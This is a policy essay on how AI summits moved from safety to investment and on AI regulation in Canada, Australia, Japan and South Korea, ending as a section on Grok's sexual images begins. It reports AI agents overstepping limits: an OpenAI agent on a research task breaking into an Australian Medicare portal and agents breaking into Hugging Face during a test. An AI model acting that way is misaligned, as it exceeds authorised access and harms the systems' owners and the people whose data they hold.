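
While Britain and the EU were deciding what to put into law, governments kept meeting at the summits that had begun at Bletchley Park. Agreements made at these summits are not binding, but developers made their voluntary safety promises at the 2024 summit in Seoul, so a later summit was the obvious place to ask whether they had kept them. The next two hosts had other priorities. In Paris in February 2025, leaders talked mostly about investment, and the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. Both countries signed the New Delhi declaration a year later, which concerns access to AI and does not contain the words "risk" or "safety".

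### Paris and the turn to investment

France and India co-chaired the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025. Emmanuel Macron used it to attract investors. At the end of the first day, he welcomed €109 billion of private investment in France, including money for data centres, and promised simpler rules (Macron, 2025, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle*). He wanted officials to approve data centres as quickly as France had rebuilt Notre-Dame, and told his audience, "Let's rush." The next day he also defended regulation, saying that AI needed rules to move forward, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*.

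The president of the European Commission, von der Leyen (2025), struck a similar balance in *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*. She said Europe could still win the global AI race by getting its industries to use AI, and announced a plan to raise €200 billion. She promised to cut red tape but defended the AI Act, which gave 450 million people one set of safety rules instead of 27, and said safety was good for business. Nine months later, the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

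In *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (Vance, 2025), the American vice-president said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry and welcomed a "deregulatory flavor" in conversations at the summit. He also warned that America would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on its technology companies. This gave other governments a reason to hesitate before regulating American developers, even if they did not want to be lenient.

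The closing statement was milder than the speeches. In the text published by Canada's Prime Minister, the signatories wanted AI to be accessible, trustworthy and sustainable, and innovation to continue without a few companies dominating the market. Participants also launched a platform for AI in the public interest and planned a network of observatories to study AI's effects on jobs. They praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety. The only specific risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the danger that AI spreads falsehoods.

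Fifty-eight states, including China, India and Japan, signed the Paris summit statement, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. The signatories did not ask frontier developers for new safety commitments. Macron and von der Leyen mainly wanted companies to invest, build data centres and adopt AI.

### Why Britain did not sign

The British government told the BBC that it agreed with much of the statement, but that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and did not adequately address harder questions about national security. By this account, Britain refused to sign because the text was too weak. Downing Street denied that it was following the Trump administration. The American government declined to give reasons, but Vance's speech suggests that the administration disliked regulation. The Law Gazette observed that the two countries had apparently refused for opposite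 reasons.

Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society, told the BBC that it was difficult to pinpoint what the British government disagreed with in the statement. UKAI, a trade body for British AI businesses, cautiously welcomed the refusal to sign, partly because it kept open the chance to work closely with American partners.

Ministers added little in the following months. In a written answer on 26 February, Patrick Vallance, a minister in the House of Lords, repeated the two reasons and said Britain would eagerly take part in future summits. In April a Liberal Democrat peer, Baroness Kramer, asked which words the government had wanted removed, and Vallance offered to write to her. In July Twycross (2025), another minister, gave a different peer the February explanation almost word for word. She added that the government had a clear ambition to introduce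 AI legislation, but it has still not done so.

Britain's explanation for refusing to sign in Paris looks weaker after New Delhi, where it signed a declaration that does not mention national security and relies on voluntary arrangements. The New Delhi text gave Britain more reason than the Paris one to object to a lack of clarity on governance. The United States also signed in New Delhi, so Britain made the same choice as Washington at both summits. That fits the Guardian's February 2025 report that ministers had delayed the frontier AI bill to align with the Trump administration. But it doesn't prove that Britain was following Washington, because the New Delhi declaration committed governments to so little that ministers may have seen no point in offending India by refusing to sign.

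### New Delhi and access to AI

In February 2026, India held the AI Impact Summit, the first of the series in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The Indian government organised it around three "sutras" (people, planet and progress) and seven "chakras", or pillars, including skills, science, energy efficiency and wider access to AI resources. *For People, Planet, and Progress*, a collection of essays by Singh and colleagues for Carnegie India, examines this framework.

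The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) supports affordable access to AI and better training for workers. Its signatories "take note" of several new projects, including a charter on spreading access to AI, a collection of successful AI uses that other countries can copy, and a network of scientific institutions. None of the projects creates an obligation, and the word "voluntary" appears ten times in a text of a few pages.

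A short passage headed "Secure and Trusted AI" comes closest to the concerns of Bletchley. The signatories thought it important to understand AI's "potential security aspects" better. They favoured voluntary, industry-led measures, technical solutions, and policies that enable innovation while promoting the public interest. They also recognised the Trusted AI Commons, a shared store of tools, benchmarks and good practice. It could help a developer or a small government test a model, but its use is voluntary.

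The embassy's copy lists 87 countries, the EU and a United Nations agricultural fund. Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* puts the total at 91 countries and organisations. The signatories include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel, which rarely sign the same document. Anda Bologa, a researcher at the Center for European Policy Analysis, thinks the organisers designed the text to win broad support, since it sets no firm expectations on testing, disclosure or liability.

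Companies made separate promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* lists eleven companies that made them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Indian developers such as Sarvam AI. The companies agreed to help measure AI's economic effects using anonymised data on how people use their products, and to improve the evaluation of AI systems in different languages and cultures.

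The promise on languages could improve safety, depending on how companies interpret it. DGA Group's *AI Impact Summit Raises Indias Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) describes it as extending safety testing to more languages. The official wording in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* concerns how effective AI systems are, and leaves companies free to choose their methods. A developer could therefore keep the promise by checking that its chatbot gives good farming advice in Tamil, without testing whether it would refuse to help someone make a poison. Neither commitment would lead a company to hold back a dangerous model, whereas the Seoul commitments might.

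### What the declarations talk about

As Bologa reports, the New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety", and it does not use "safe" either. The table shows how often four words appear in the main text from each summit, excluding its title. The counts include plurals and compounds such as "risk-based", but not related words such as "safe" or "innovative".

| Text | "risk" | "safety" | "innovation" | "growth" |
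|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 18 | 12 | 2 | 2 |
| Seoul Declaration, May 2024 | 4 | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Paris statement, February 2025 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2 |

The Bletchley text is the longest of the four, which accounts for some of the early decline in mentions. Relative to its length, the Seoul Declaration mentions safety about as often as the Bletchley Declaration. The word "risk" was already much rarer in Seoul, but "safety" did not become less frequent until Paris.

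The counts for "innovation" and "growth" in the declarations hardly change between Bletchley and New Delhi. Governments were already praising both at Bletchley, but they later stopped discussing danger. Someone who listened only to Macron's and Vance's speeches would expect "growth" to have become the dominant theme.

Word counts are only a rough measure of how much the signatories discussed danger. Of the four uses of "safety" in the Paris statement, one is part of the Bletchley summit's name and another refers to what earlier summits had achieved. A writer can also discuss a danger without using either word, as British ministers often do when they speak of "security". But the New Delhi signatories did not use other words to describe dangers from frontier models, and they wrote nothing about models that help people build weapons or that evade human control.

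The table uses the declaration that leaders agreed in Seoul, but ministers adopted a longer statement the next day. The ministers' statement, reproduced with the declaration in the Australian Department of Industry's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), covers chemical and biological weapons and AI that copies itself without permission. Anyone who counted that statement instead would date the turn away from risk to Paris.

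The number of signatories also grew, from 28 countries at Bletchley to about three times as many in New Delhi, and a larger group may agree only on vaguer language. The group's size can't fully explain the vaguer language, because Britain, France, India, the United States and many others signed both texts and could have issued a stronger statement of their own alongside the New Delhi one.

Above all, the counts are a poor guide to the law. When the EU signed in New Delhi, the duties it imposes on frontier developers were already in force, and it gained the power to enforce them less than six months later. Britain's AI Security Institute continued to study loss of control. The absence of the word "safety" from a declaration is evidence of what governments wanted to say together in public, but for most of them it is weak evidence of what they were doing at home.

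### What happened to the promises made in Seoul

The change of subject did more harm to the voluntary promises, which depend on governments and the public paying attention. In Seoul, companies had promised to publish safety frameworks before the summit in France, so Paris was the natural moment to check. It would have been easy to confirm whether each company had published a framework, although judging whether a framework is any good takes expertise.

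The Seoul summit offered a precedent for checking on earlier commitments. Its programme, the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), shows that the organisers planned to ask a limited number of participants how they were fulfilling the commitments made at Bletchley. In Paris the signatories only "note" the companies' voluntary commitments and do not list who had kept them. The New Delhi declaration mentions neither the commitments nor the earlier summits. Officials may have questioned companies in private, but neither text names a company that had missed the deadline. Outsiders such as METR kept track of compliance instead.

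Governments also left some of their own plans out of the Paris statement. Ministers in Seoul intended to work with companies and researchers on thresholds for severe risk and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris, but the statement contains none.

A developer that had not kept its promises could conclude from this silence that the governments that had celebrated those promises in May 2024 would not embarrass it nine months later. By 2026 those governments were welcoming new promises on other subjects. At least five of the companies that made the New Delhi commitments had also signed in Seoul, and the declaration contained no request that they account for the old promises first.

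A developer that had published a thorough framework met the same silence, so the silence did not reward lighter safeguards. But that developer had spent money and accepted limits on what it could release, and it got no public credit. The silence matters less for companies that sell frontier models in Europe, because EU law now requires much of what they promised.

### The case for a wider agenda

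Defenders of the later summits can fairly say that Bletchley's agenda was narrow. Its declaration did mention bias, privacy and the needs of developing countries, but the work it planned concerned frontier models, which a few companies in a few countries develop. Governments with little computing power and few trained engineers have other problems. UN Secretary-General António Guterres warned in a speech against a world of AI "haves" and "have-nots" and said that most developing nations were being left out. Many of the countries that signed in New Delhi had not been at Bletchley, and a summit about thresholds for biological weapons would have offered them little they could use.

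Bologa gives a less charitable account of the shift, in which governments began to see AI as an asset to compete for rather than a hazard to contain. Both accounts can be true. The fairness argument fits New Delhi much better than Paris, which was largely about attracting capital to France and Europe, both already wealthy.

Safety work also continued elsewhere. The International AI Safety Report, which grew out of the Bletchley summit, summarizes what scientists know about the risks of advanced AI. An interim version came out in time for the Seoul summit, where leaders said they would use such assessments to guide policy, and the full report followed before Paris. The renamed network of safety institutes kept meeting to discuss testing methods. Scientists can probably do this work better away from a summit with dozens of heads of government.

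The weakness of this division of labour is that scientists can describe a risk but can't press companies to act on it, while leaders can press companies but must first pay attention to the findings. Neither the Paris statement nor the New Delhi declaration mentions the International AI Safety Report, although the governments in Seoul had looked forward to it. Both texts had room for safety as well as access. A paragraph asking companies to report on their Seoul promises would not have weakened a plan to train workers in Kenya or share computing power with Bangladesh.

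### Geneva in June 2027

Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) lists the summit's two priorities as using AI to bring prosperity and progress to everyone and encouraging "trustworthy, responsible and safe use". Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, is leading the preparations. The government plans to spend nearly six million francs on the summit, according to ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026).

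The Swiss had begun work on the agenda before the incidents of 2026. Officials, companies, academics and campaigners met on 1 April to discuss it, according to Digital Watch's *Report on Geneva 2027 AI Summit preparations available*. In July the Swiss minister Albert Rösti spoke at the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI governance, a forum that the signatories in Paris had promised to help start. La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026) reports that he wanted the summit to address participation by all countries, including developing ones, and wanted AI governance to work in practice. He named arbitrary surveillance, disinformation and the weakening of institutions as threats.

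Ministers settled the two priorities in mid-August, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face but before most of the autumn's revelations. They put "safe" back into a summit's aims, which the New Delhi signatories had not done, but the phrase refers to the *use* of AI, whereas the break-in happened during a developer's own test. In September a preparatory event in Lausanne, part of the official "Road to Geneva", covered sovereignty, security and governance, according to ICTjournal's *Trust Valley prépare le terrain pour le Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). These plans give little sign that the incidents have changed the agenda, although the Swiss have until June to revise it.

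Other governments may push them to. The Geneva summit falls during Britain's presidency of the G20, when Andy Burnham wants agreement on his Manchester Compact, and he could use the summit to win support from countries outside the G20. More modestly, Switzerland could, without negotiating a new text, ask each company that signed in Seoul to report on what it has done since, as the organisers in Seoul did with the promises from Bletchley. It could then publish the answers and name the companies that gave none.

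## Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea

At the end of 2024, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea were all working on AI laws. Canada's bill died in January 2025, and Australia set its proposed rules aside in December 2025. Japan passed a law without penalties. South Korea passed one with safety duties for the largest models, then promised that it would normally not fine companies for at least a year. In 2026, Canadians learned that OpenAI had banned a mass killer from ChatGPT before the killings and had not told the police, and Australians learned that an OpenAI agent had broken into a government health website.

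### Canada drops one bill and writes another

Justin Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of Bill C-27. The act would have made companies assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Fines for the worst offences could have reached 5% of a company's worldwide revenue. In late 2023 ministers proposed amendments that would have added duties for general-purpose models.

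MPs were still examining the AI bill on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and suspended Parliament, which ended all unfinished bills. The AI bill therefore failed because of a domestic political crisis, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, and no minister had to argue that it was too strict.

Canada's policy changed five months later, when a new government under Mark Carney could have brought the bill back. Evan Solomon, Canada's first AI minister, used his first speech to promise a move away from "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", Global News reported. He said he would focus on the economic benefits of AI, and that any regulation would focus on data protection and privacy. MobileSyrup's *Canada’s new AI minister says he won’t ‘over-index’ on AI regulation* quotes him as saying that Canada's fight was not to prevent or constrain change. But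 according to BetaKit's *AI minister Evan Solomon wary of overdoing regulation*, he also compared regulation to making sure that a bucking horse "doesn't kick people in the face", and said that C-27 was "not gone".

A year later the emphasis was much the same. Carney launched a national strategy, "AI for All", on 4 June 2026, and the Government of Canada's *Minister Solomon highlights Canada’s National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) introduces it in terms of productivity and competitiveness. But ministers were about to propose their first binding rules for chatbots, in response to a shooting in British Columbia.

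### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI's automated systems had flagged the killer's ChatGPT conversations several times in June 2025, according to the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*. The company banned the account but did not contact the police until after the attack.

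Solomon summoned OpenAI's senior staff to a meeting on 24 February. In Bloomberg's *Canada Wants OpenAI to Give Safety Proposals After Mass Shooting* (2026), he said he was disappointed that they had brought no substantial new safety measures. He expected AI companies to pass on credible warnings of violence "in a timely and responsible way", but he had no law with which to enforce this.

The case changed policy. Osman (2026) reports that ministers began to talk publicly about regulating chatbots after they learned what OpenAI had known. They reconvened an expert group on online safety in March, and on 10 June they introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers chatbots as well as social media. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that parts of the bill resemble an Online Harms Act, a bill about social media that the previous government proposed in 2024 but never passed.

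Tumbler Ridge was one reason for adding them. The Centre's brief urging ministers to do so also cited xAI's chatbot Grok, which users had got to produce sexual images of women and children without their consent. The provisions on emergencies closely fit the shooting. According to the Government of Canada's *Highlights from Bill C-34, the proposed Safe Social Media Act*, if a user expressed an intention to hurt others, the service would have to interrupt the conversation and direct the user to human support. Companies would also have to reduce the risk that a chatbot encourages violence or suicide, manipulates people into staying, or poses as a person or a licensed professional.

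It is less clear that the bill would have led OpenAI to call the police. OpenAI's systems had already spotted the conversations, so the failure lay in the decision that followed. The question of when companies should notify the national police force prompted the bill, but the bill provides only for advisory guidelines, which a new Digital Safety Commission has yet to write. Advocates told Osman that rules meant to prevent another tragedy could expose the intimate things people tell chatbots, and a company that feared a fine might report far too many of its users.

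In *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, Geist (2026) criticises ministers for leaving dozens of important questions to later regulations. One MP defended this by saying that settling them all now would take a 1,500-page bill. In The Canadian Press' *Feds’ AI bill good ‘first step’* (2026), Wyatt Tessari L'Allié, the founder of a Canadian AI safety group, called the bill an important first step and said its effect would depend on the details.

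The commission could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and criminal fines could reach C$20 million or 5%. These are close to the penalties in the bill that lapsed. In *AI minister affirms Canada will have tech super-regulator "with teeth"* (2026), Solomon promised "billions of dollars in fines". At 3%, only a company with revenue of more than C$33 billion a year could face a penalty of even C$1 billion.

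Public pressure grew again in September. Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT had vividly described to the Tumbler Ridge shooter how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister not aware of specifics of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT interactions*). If so, OpenAI's safeguards had failed during the conversation as well as afterwards. Solomon's office said he had not known of these exchanges. A few days later Carney said Parliament would address AI safety in the autumn, but Karadeglija could not establish whether he meant C-34 or something new (2026, *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports*).

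Parliament did not finish its work on Bill C-34 that autumn. By 5 December a committee had one day of public testimony left and would turn to amendments in the new year, according to MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The government has a majority, so it can probably pass the bill when it chooses.

### What Canada does about frontier models

C-34 regulates conversations between chatbots and the public. It would do little about an unreleased model that escapes from a test, or about a developer that skips testing for dangerous abilities. When a reporter asked Solomon in November whether Canada had enough safeguards, he accepted that the "alignment problem", in which an AI "goes rogue and does something else", was a real concern. *Minister shares concerns about 'frontier of AI'* (Jäger, 2026) reports that his domestic answer began with legislation on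 deleting personal data, removing deepfakes and stopping shops from using surveillance to set prices. Those may be good laws, but none of them addresses the risk of a model going rogue.

Canada has put another C$50 million into its AI Safety Institute, which tests models and studies incidents. That matches the institute's original budget, so its capacity has grown since the bill that would have regulated developers lapsed. The institute works with Britain on alignment. Like the British institute, it depends on developers' cooperation, because Canada has not replaced the bill with anything that would oblige them to hand over a model.

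Canada is also paying for research. Solomon named Yoshua Bengio, who is trying to build an AI designed to be incapable of going rogue. In The Canadian Press' *AI minister says Canada working ‘alongside’ partners on AI safety* (2026), Solomon presented the C$150 million for this work as a Canadian investment, but Jäger attributes the sum to Canada and Germany together.

Carney and Solomon have proposed an international Technology Stability Board through which countries would cooperate on testing, incident reporting and model releases. It is modelled on the Financial Stability Board, where finance ministries, central banks and regulators coordinate the rules for banks. Neither board could bind its members, but the Financial Stability Board's recommendations are influential because most members have domestic bank regulators with legal powers. Canada has no such regulator for frontier AI. When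 journalists asked Solomon in September whether Canada was leading the effort, he pointed to the domestic rules on chatbots.

Abandoning the 2022 bill spared every developer the same duties, so it didn't reward weak safeguards. OpenAI was not penalised for its handling of the killer's account, but a more careful company would not have faced a penalty either, and OpenAI received no other visible favour.

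One part of C-34 would reward stronger safeguards. Social media services would have to bar users under 16, but a service could win an exemption by showing the commission that its product is safe for children. However, the ban could begin before the commission is ready to examine safeguards, a scheme MediaPolicy.ca describes as "ban first, exempt later". That may weaken the incentive, since even well-designed services would have to bar under-16s until the commission was ready. Emily Laidlaw, a law professor at the University of Calgary, advised MPs to delay the ban until the commission can judge applications.

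### Australia sets its guardrails aside

In September 2024 Australia's industry department proposed ten mandatory "guardrails" for AI in high-risk settings. Companies would have had to manage risks, test their systems before and after release, ensure that people could intervene, keep records, and complete an assessment showing that they complied. The proposal also covered the most capable general-purpose models, on the ground that nobody can foresee all their uses. Ministers had not yet decided whether to put the guardrails in a single AI Act or spread them across existing laws.

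In August 2025 Australia's Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, recommended pausing the proposed mandatory guardrails for AI until regulators had checked existing law for gaps. It estimated that AI could add A$116 billion to the economy over ten years and feared that poorly designed rules would put some of that at risk. The National AI Plan of December 2025 did not go ahead with the guardrails. It relied instead on existing laws and regulators, with further changes where regulators found a need.

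Australia had announced an AI Safety Institute the month before, with just under A$30 million in funding, to test models and advise regulators. The country had belonged to the international network of such institutes for a year without having one. As in Canada, the government gained staff who could find dangerous flaws but dropped a proposal to require companies to check for them.

The case for waiting was reasonable, because a biased hiring tool can break discrimination law whether or not Parliament passes an AI Act, and a second set of duties may add cost without adding much protection. Australia is also generally willing to regulate technology companies, and the Canadian government cites Australia's online safety law, along with Britain's and the EU's, as a precedent for C-34. The argument for waiting is weaker for frontier models, because discrimination, privacy and consumer law mostly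 deal with harm to identifiable people after it has happened. They offer little guidance on how a developer should contain an AI agent during a test.

### The break-in at the Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching public spending on medicines in an internal OpenAI exercise, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026). Customers give agents this kind of research task every day, whereas the agents that broke into Hugging Face a month later were taking a test of their hacking ability.

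The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the incident public in New York on 23 September. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that the agent had reached both public and non-public files. *OpenAI’s agent hacking Australia is a warning for governments everywhere* (Hall, 2026) describes the files as health care records, but *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026) reports that the agents did not get into individuals' medical records, though the portal held private information. Albanese said there had been no wider compromise of the government's network.

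Albanese seemed at least as angry that OpenAI had not told Australian officials about the break-in until almost three months after it happened. He called the incident "obviously unacceptable" and criticised the company's response. On 29 September OpenAI apologised, admitted that it should have told the government promptly after discovering the breaches, and offered to help Australia develop practical ways of handling such incidents. Three days later, ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reported a further disclosure.

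An offer of help from the company responsible is a poor substitute for a duty to report, such as the one in the EU's AI Act. Albanese had to rely on OpenAI to decide whether and when to admit what had happened. The victim of a hack can also report it, but only after noticing it.

The abandoned guardrails might not have helped much. None of the ten specifically required telling the government about an incident, and rules for high-risk uses in Australia probably would not have governed an experiment inside an American company. A law written after June 2026 would probably emphasize containment and disclosure more than human oversight of hiring software. Australian ministers could therefore admit that there is a gap in the country's rules without conceding that they were wrong to drop this proposal.

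Dropping it gave every developer the same relief, so it does not meet the test for a reward. The late disclosure is harder to judge. OpenAI avoided three months of bad publicity by staying silent, while a company that disclosed in June would have been criticized immediately and gained nothing from its honesty. OpenAI benefited because there was no deadline for disclosure, a gap officials had not created to help anyone. The next developer still has a reason to wait, though Albanese's anger and OpenAI's apology are reasons to disclose sooner.

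### Japan's law without fines

Japan's AI Promotion Act passed in May 2025 and took full effect that September. Its main purpose is to get more people and companies in Japan to develop and use AI. It requires no licences or tests and imposes no fines.

Japan reached its approach without abandoning a stricter bill. A government study group spent the second half of 2024 considering whether the country needed an AI law. It concluded that existing law should deal with most harms, that ministers should rely on companies' own efforts where possible, and that the state needed a better way to find out what was happening. The group was concerned about both public anxiety over AI and how little Japan was using it.

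The Act sets up an AI Strategic Headquarters, which the prime minister chairs and every cabinet minister joins, to draw up a national plan. The government then issues guidelines on the proper development and use of AI, in line with international norms. Officials collect information and study cases in which AI has infringed people's rights. Based on their findings, they can give a company guidance or advice and inform the public. Companies that develop or provide AI must cooperate with government measures, but the Act sets no penalty for refusing.

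Officials are counting on companies to protect their reputations. A company that sells to Japanese banks, manufacturers and ministries may not want the government to announce that the company ignored advice about a dangerous product. Japanese ministries also have a long tradition of steering companies through informal guidance, and a firm that expects to deal with the same officials for decades has good reason to listen. A foreign developer with a small office in Tokyo has less reason to do so. The law still gives officials the means to monitor companies, and in the research on American polluters, companies that were closely monitored kept their promises better.

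Ministers used the Act's planning powers in December 2025 to adopt guidelines and the first national plan, which aims to make Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. In January 2026 the government asked X to deal with the sexual images that Grok was producing, which is the kind of request the Act is meant to support. This was a fairly easy case because the images had already caused an international scandal. It would be harder to persuade a developer to delay a profitable model because of a risk that had not yet materialised, as safeguards against catastrophic misuse sometimes require.

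Japan also set up an AI safety institute in February 2024, before most other countries did. The institute publishes guidance on evaluating and red-teaming one's own models, but the Act does not entitle it to test models before release.

A company that cooperates under this law is at some disadvantage, because it spends staff time answering questions and may change its product, while a company that refuses avoids that expense and pays no fine. But the government does not reward refusal, and officials can publicise it, which may harm the company. Whether the disadvantage matters depends on how often officials are willing to publicise refusals.

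### South Korea's duties for the largest models

Of the four countries, South Korea went furthest in regulating AI. Its parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and the Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Like the EU's law, it has separate rules for very large models, for labelling AI-generated content, and for "high-impact" AI in fields such as health, energy, hiring and lending.

South Korea's rules for large models apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10²⁶ calculations. The implementing decree adds conditions about how advanced a system is and how widely it could cause harm. The EU's threshold is a tenth of South Korea's, so a model can be subject to the EU's strictest duties without being covered by the Korean rules. Developers seldom publish how much computing they used, so outsiders often have to guess which models the Korean rules cover.

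Under Article 32, the developer of such a system must:

- identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life;
- set up a way of monitoring and responding to safety incidents;
- submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT.

South Korea's Act overlaps with the Seoul commitments but leaves out the promise to hold back a model that is too dangerous. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in South Korea to give the ministry a point of contact. The Act also gives the country's AI safety institute a legal basis, which British MPs have wanted for the UK's institute.

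The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000, and the ministry can't impose it just because a company breaks a safety duty. It must first investigate, then order the company to correct the problem or suspend the service, and can fine the company only if it ignores the order. If a developer had to spend a billion won on testing to comply, the fine for defying the order would be at most 3% of that. A large company would be unlikely to defy the ministry openly to save a billion won, given the damage to its reputation, but the fine itself adds almost no pressure to comply.

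The ministry also announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not impose fines and would investigate only in exceptional cases, such as deaths or serious human rights violations. Officials would instead answer companies' questions. Amazon's cloud computing arm, AWS, praised this emphasis on guidance over punishment as a reference for other countries, according to *AWS "한국 AI 기본법, 글로벌 규제의 참고 사례"* (심, 2026). AWS sells AI services in South Korea and would have to follow the rules, so its approval is not very strong evidence that the balance is right.

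Companies needed some of the guidance. Edaily's *AI기본법 시행 반년* (2026) reports that six months after the AI Basic Act took effect, businesses were still unsure which systems counted as high-impact. In November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer, said it remained unclear who owed which duties. Kang also worried that the law lacked adequate procedures for deciding who was responsible and compensating victims when AI that acts by itself causes an accident, according to *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선* (김, 2026). The EU cited missing standards to justify postponing its high-risk rules. South Korea had a similar problem but imposed the duties on time and delayed the penalties, which at least gives companies a reason to begin the work.

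Growth remained South Korea's larger concern. Amendments requiring public bodies to give priority consideration to AI products and services took effect on 21 July 2026. In August the new deputy head of the president's AI council, Ha Jung-woo, argued that South Korea must keep building its own models. He cited America's June restriction on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and warned that such controls could return at any time (Nam, 2026, *New AI policy chief warns of export control risks*). The restriction strengthened the security case for domestic models, though governments had discussed a different kind of security in Seoul in 2024.

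### Comparing the four

| Country | What happened to the general AI rules | Strongest sanction in those rules |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Bill lapsed in January 2025; a narrower bill covering chatbots was in committee in December 2026 | 5% of worldwide revenue, in both bills |
| Australia | Guardrails proposed in September 2024 and set aside in December 2025 | Never settled |
| Japan | Law in full effect since September 2025 | None; officials can advise and publicise |
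| South Korea | Law in effect since January 2026, with a grace period of at least a year | 30 million won, after a company ignores an order |

Japan and South Korea both depend on companies caring what officials think of them, because Japan's law has no fines and South Korea's fines are too small to worry a frontier developer. South Korea's advantage is that its law specifies what a developer must do. If the developer of a very large model has no system for handling incidents, the ministry can cite a breach of the law, and a future parliament could raise the fine with a short amendment. Canada and Australia would first have to write such duties into law.

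Canada's AI bill lapsed, Australia shelved its guardrails, Japan set no penalties, and South Korea gave companies a grace period. This relief covers careful and careless companies alike, so no developer would have lost it by being more careful. South Korea's threshold distinguishes between developers by the size of their models and the harm they could do, but a company could not get under it by weakening its safeguards.

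Complying early puts companies at a greater disadvantage under some of these arrangements than others. A Canadian or Australian company that prepared early for a law that never came may have wasted some money, though it probably kept the benefit of better testing. In South Korea the duties already apply. A developer that complied in January 2026 has paid to do so for a year in which a rival could ignore the duties at little risk. The grace period's promised minimum ends in January 2027, and if the ministry extends it, the rival will keep that advantage for longer.

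## How governments responded to Grok's sexual images

Around the start of 2026, users of the social media platform X got its chatbot, Grok, to publish millions of sexualised images, mostly of women. Many showed real people who had not consented. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, had promoted the chatbot as less restricted than its rivals. Governments that were talking mainly about innovation still reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, Britain and the European Union opened investigations, and the EU later banned AI systems that make such images. By early December 2026, neither investigation had led to a finding against X.

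### What Grok produced

In August 2025 xAI gave Grok's website a "spicy mode" for making adult content. Users could also ask Grok's public account on X to alter a photograph that someone else had posted, and the account would post the result as a public reply. During December more and more users asked it to undress women or put them in bikinis, and requests jumped on 31 December after Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that the account posted over 4.4 million images in the nine days from then, compared with about 312,000 in the nine days before.

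Two separate counts provide the best estimates of how many of the images were sexual. For the New York Times, Conger and colleagues ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to classify images as sexual or not, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 1.8 million were sexualised images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated a total of just over three million, including images of men and children. Musk had sued the group in 2023 over earlier research on X, which might raise doubts about its impartiality, but the newspaper also found well over a million using its own method.

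Neither figure shows how many people had not consented. The group did not examine the original photographs or the users' requests, and it counted images of people in swimwear as "sexualised", according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. Its sample contained 101 sexualised images of children, from which it estimated a total of about 23,000. With so few in the sample, chance alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) gives 23,000 as the minimum number of child sexual abuse images, but that number is a central estimate, and some of the images may not meet the legal definition.

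xAI lacked safeguards that its competitors already had. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026), a brief by a European non-profit, reports that users didn't have to trick Grok, because simple requests worked. When Reuters reporters later tried similar requests on ChatGPT and Meta's chatbot, both refused, according to Devdiscourse's *Controversy Over Elon Musk's Grok* (2026). Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025. X's three annual risk reports under EU law did not assess Grok, and one of them classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk.

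On 3 January Musk warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

### The first responses

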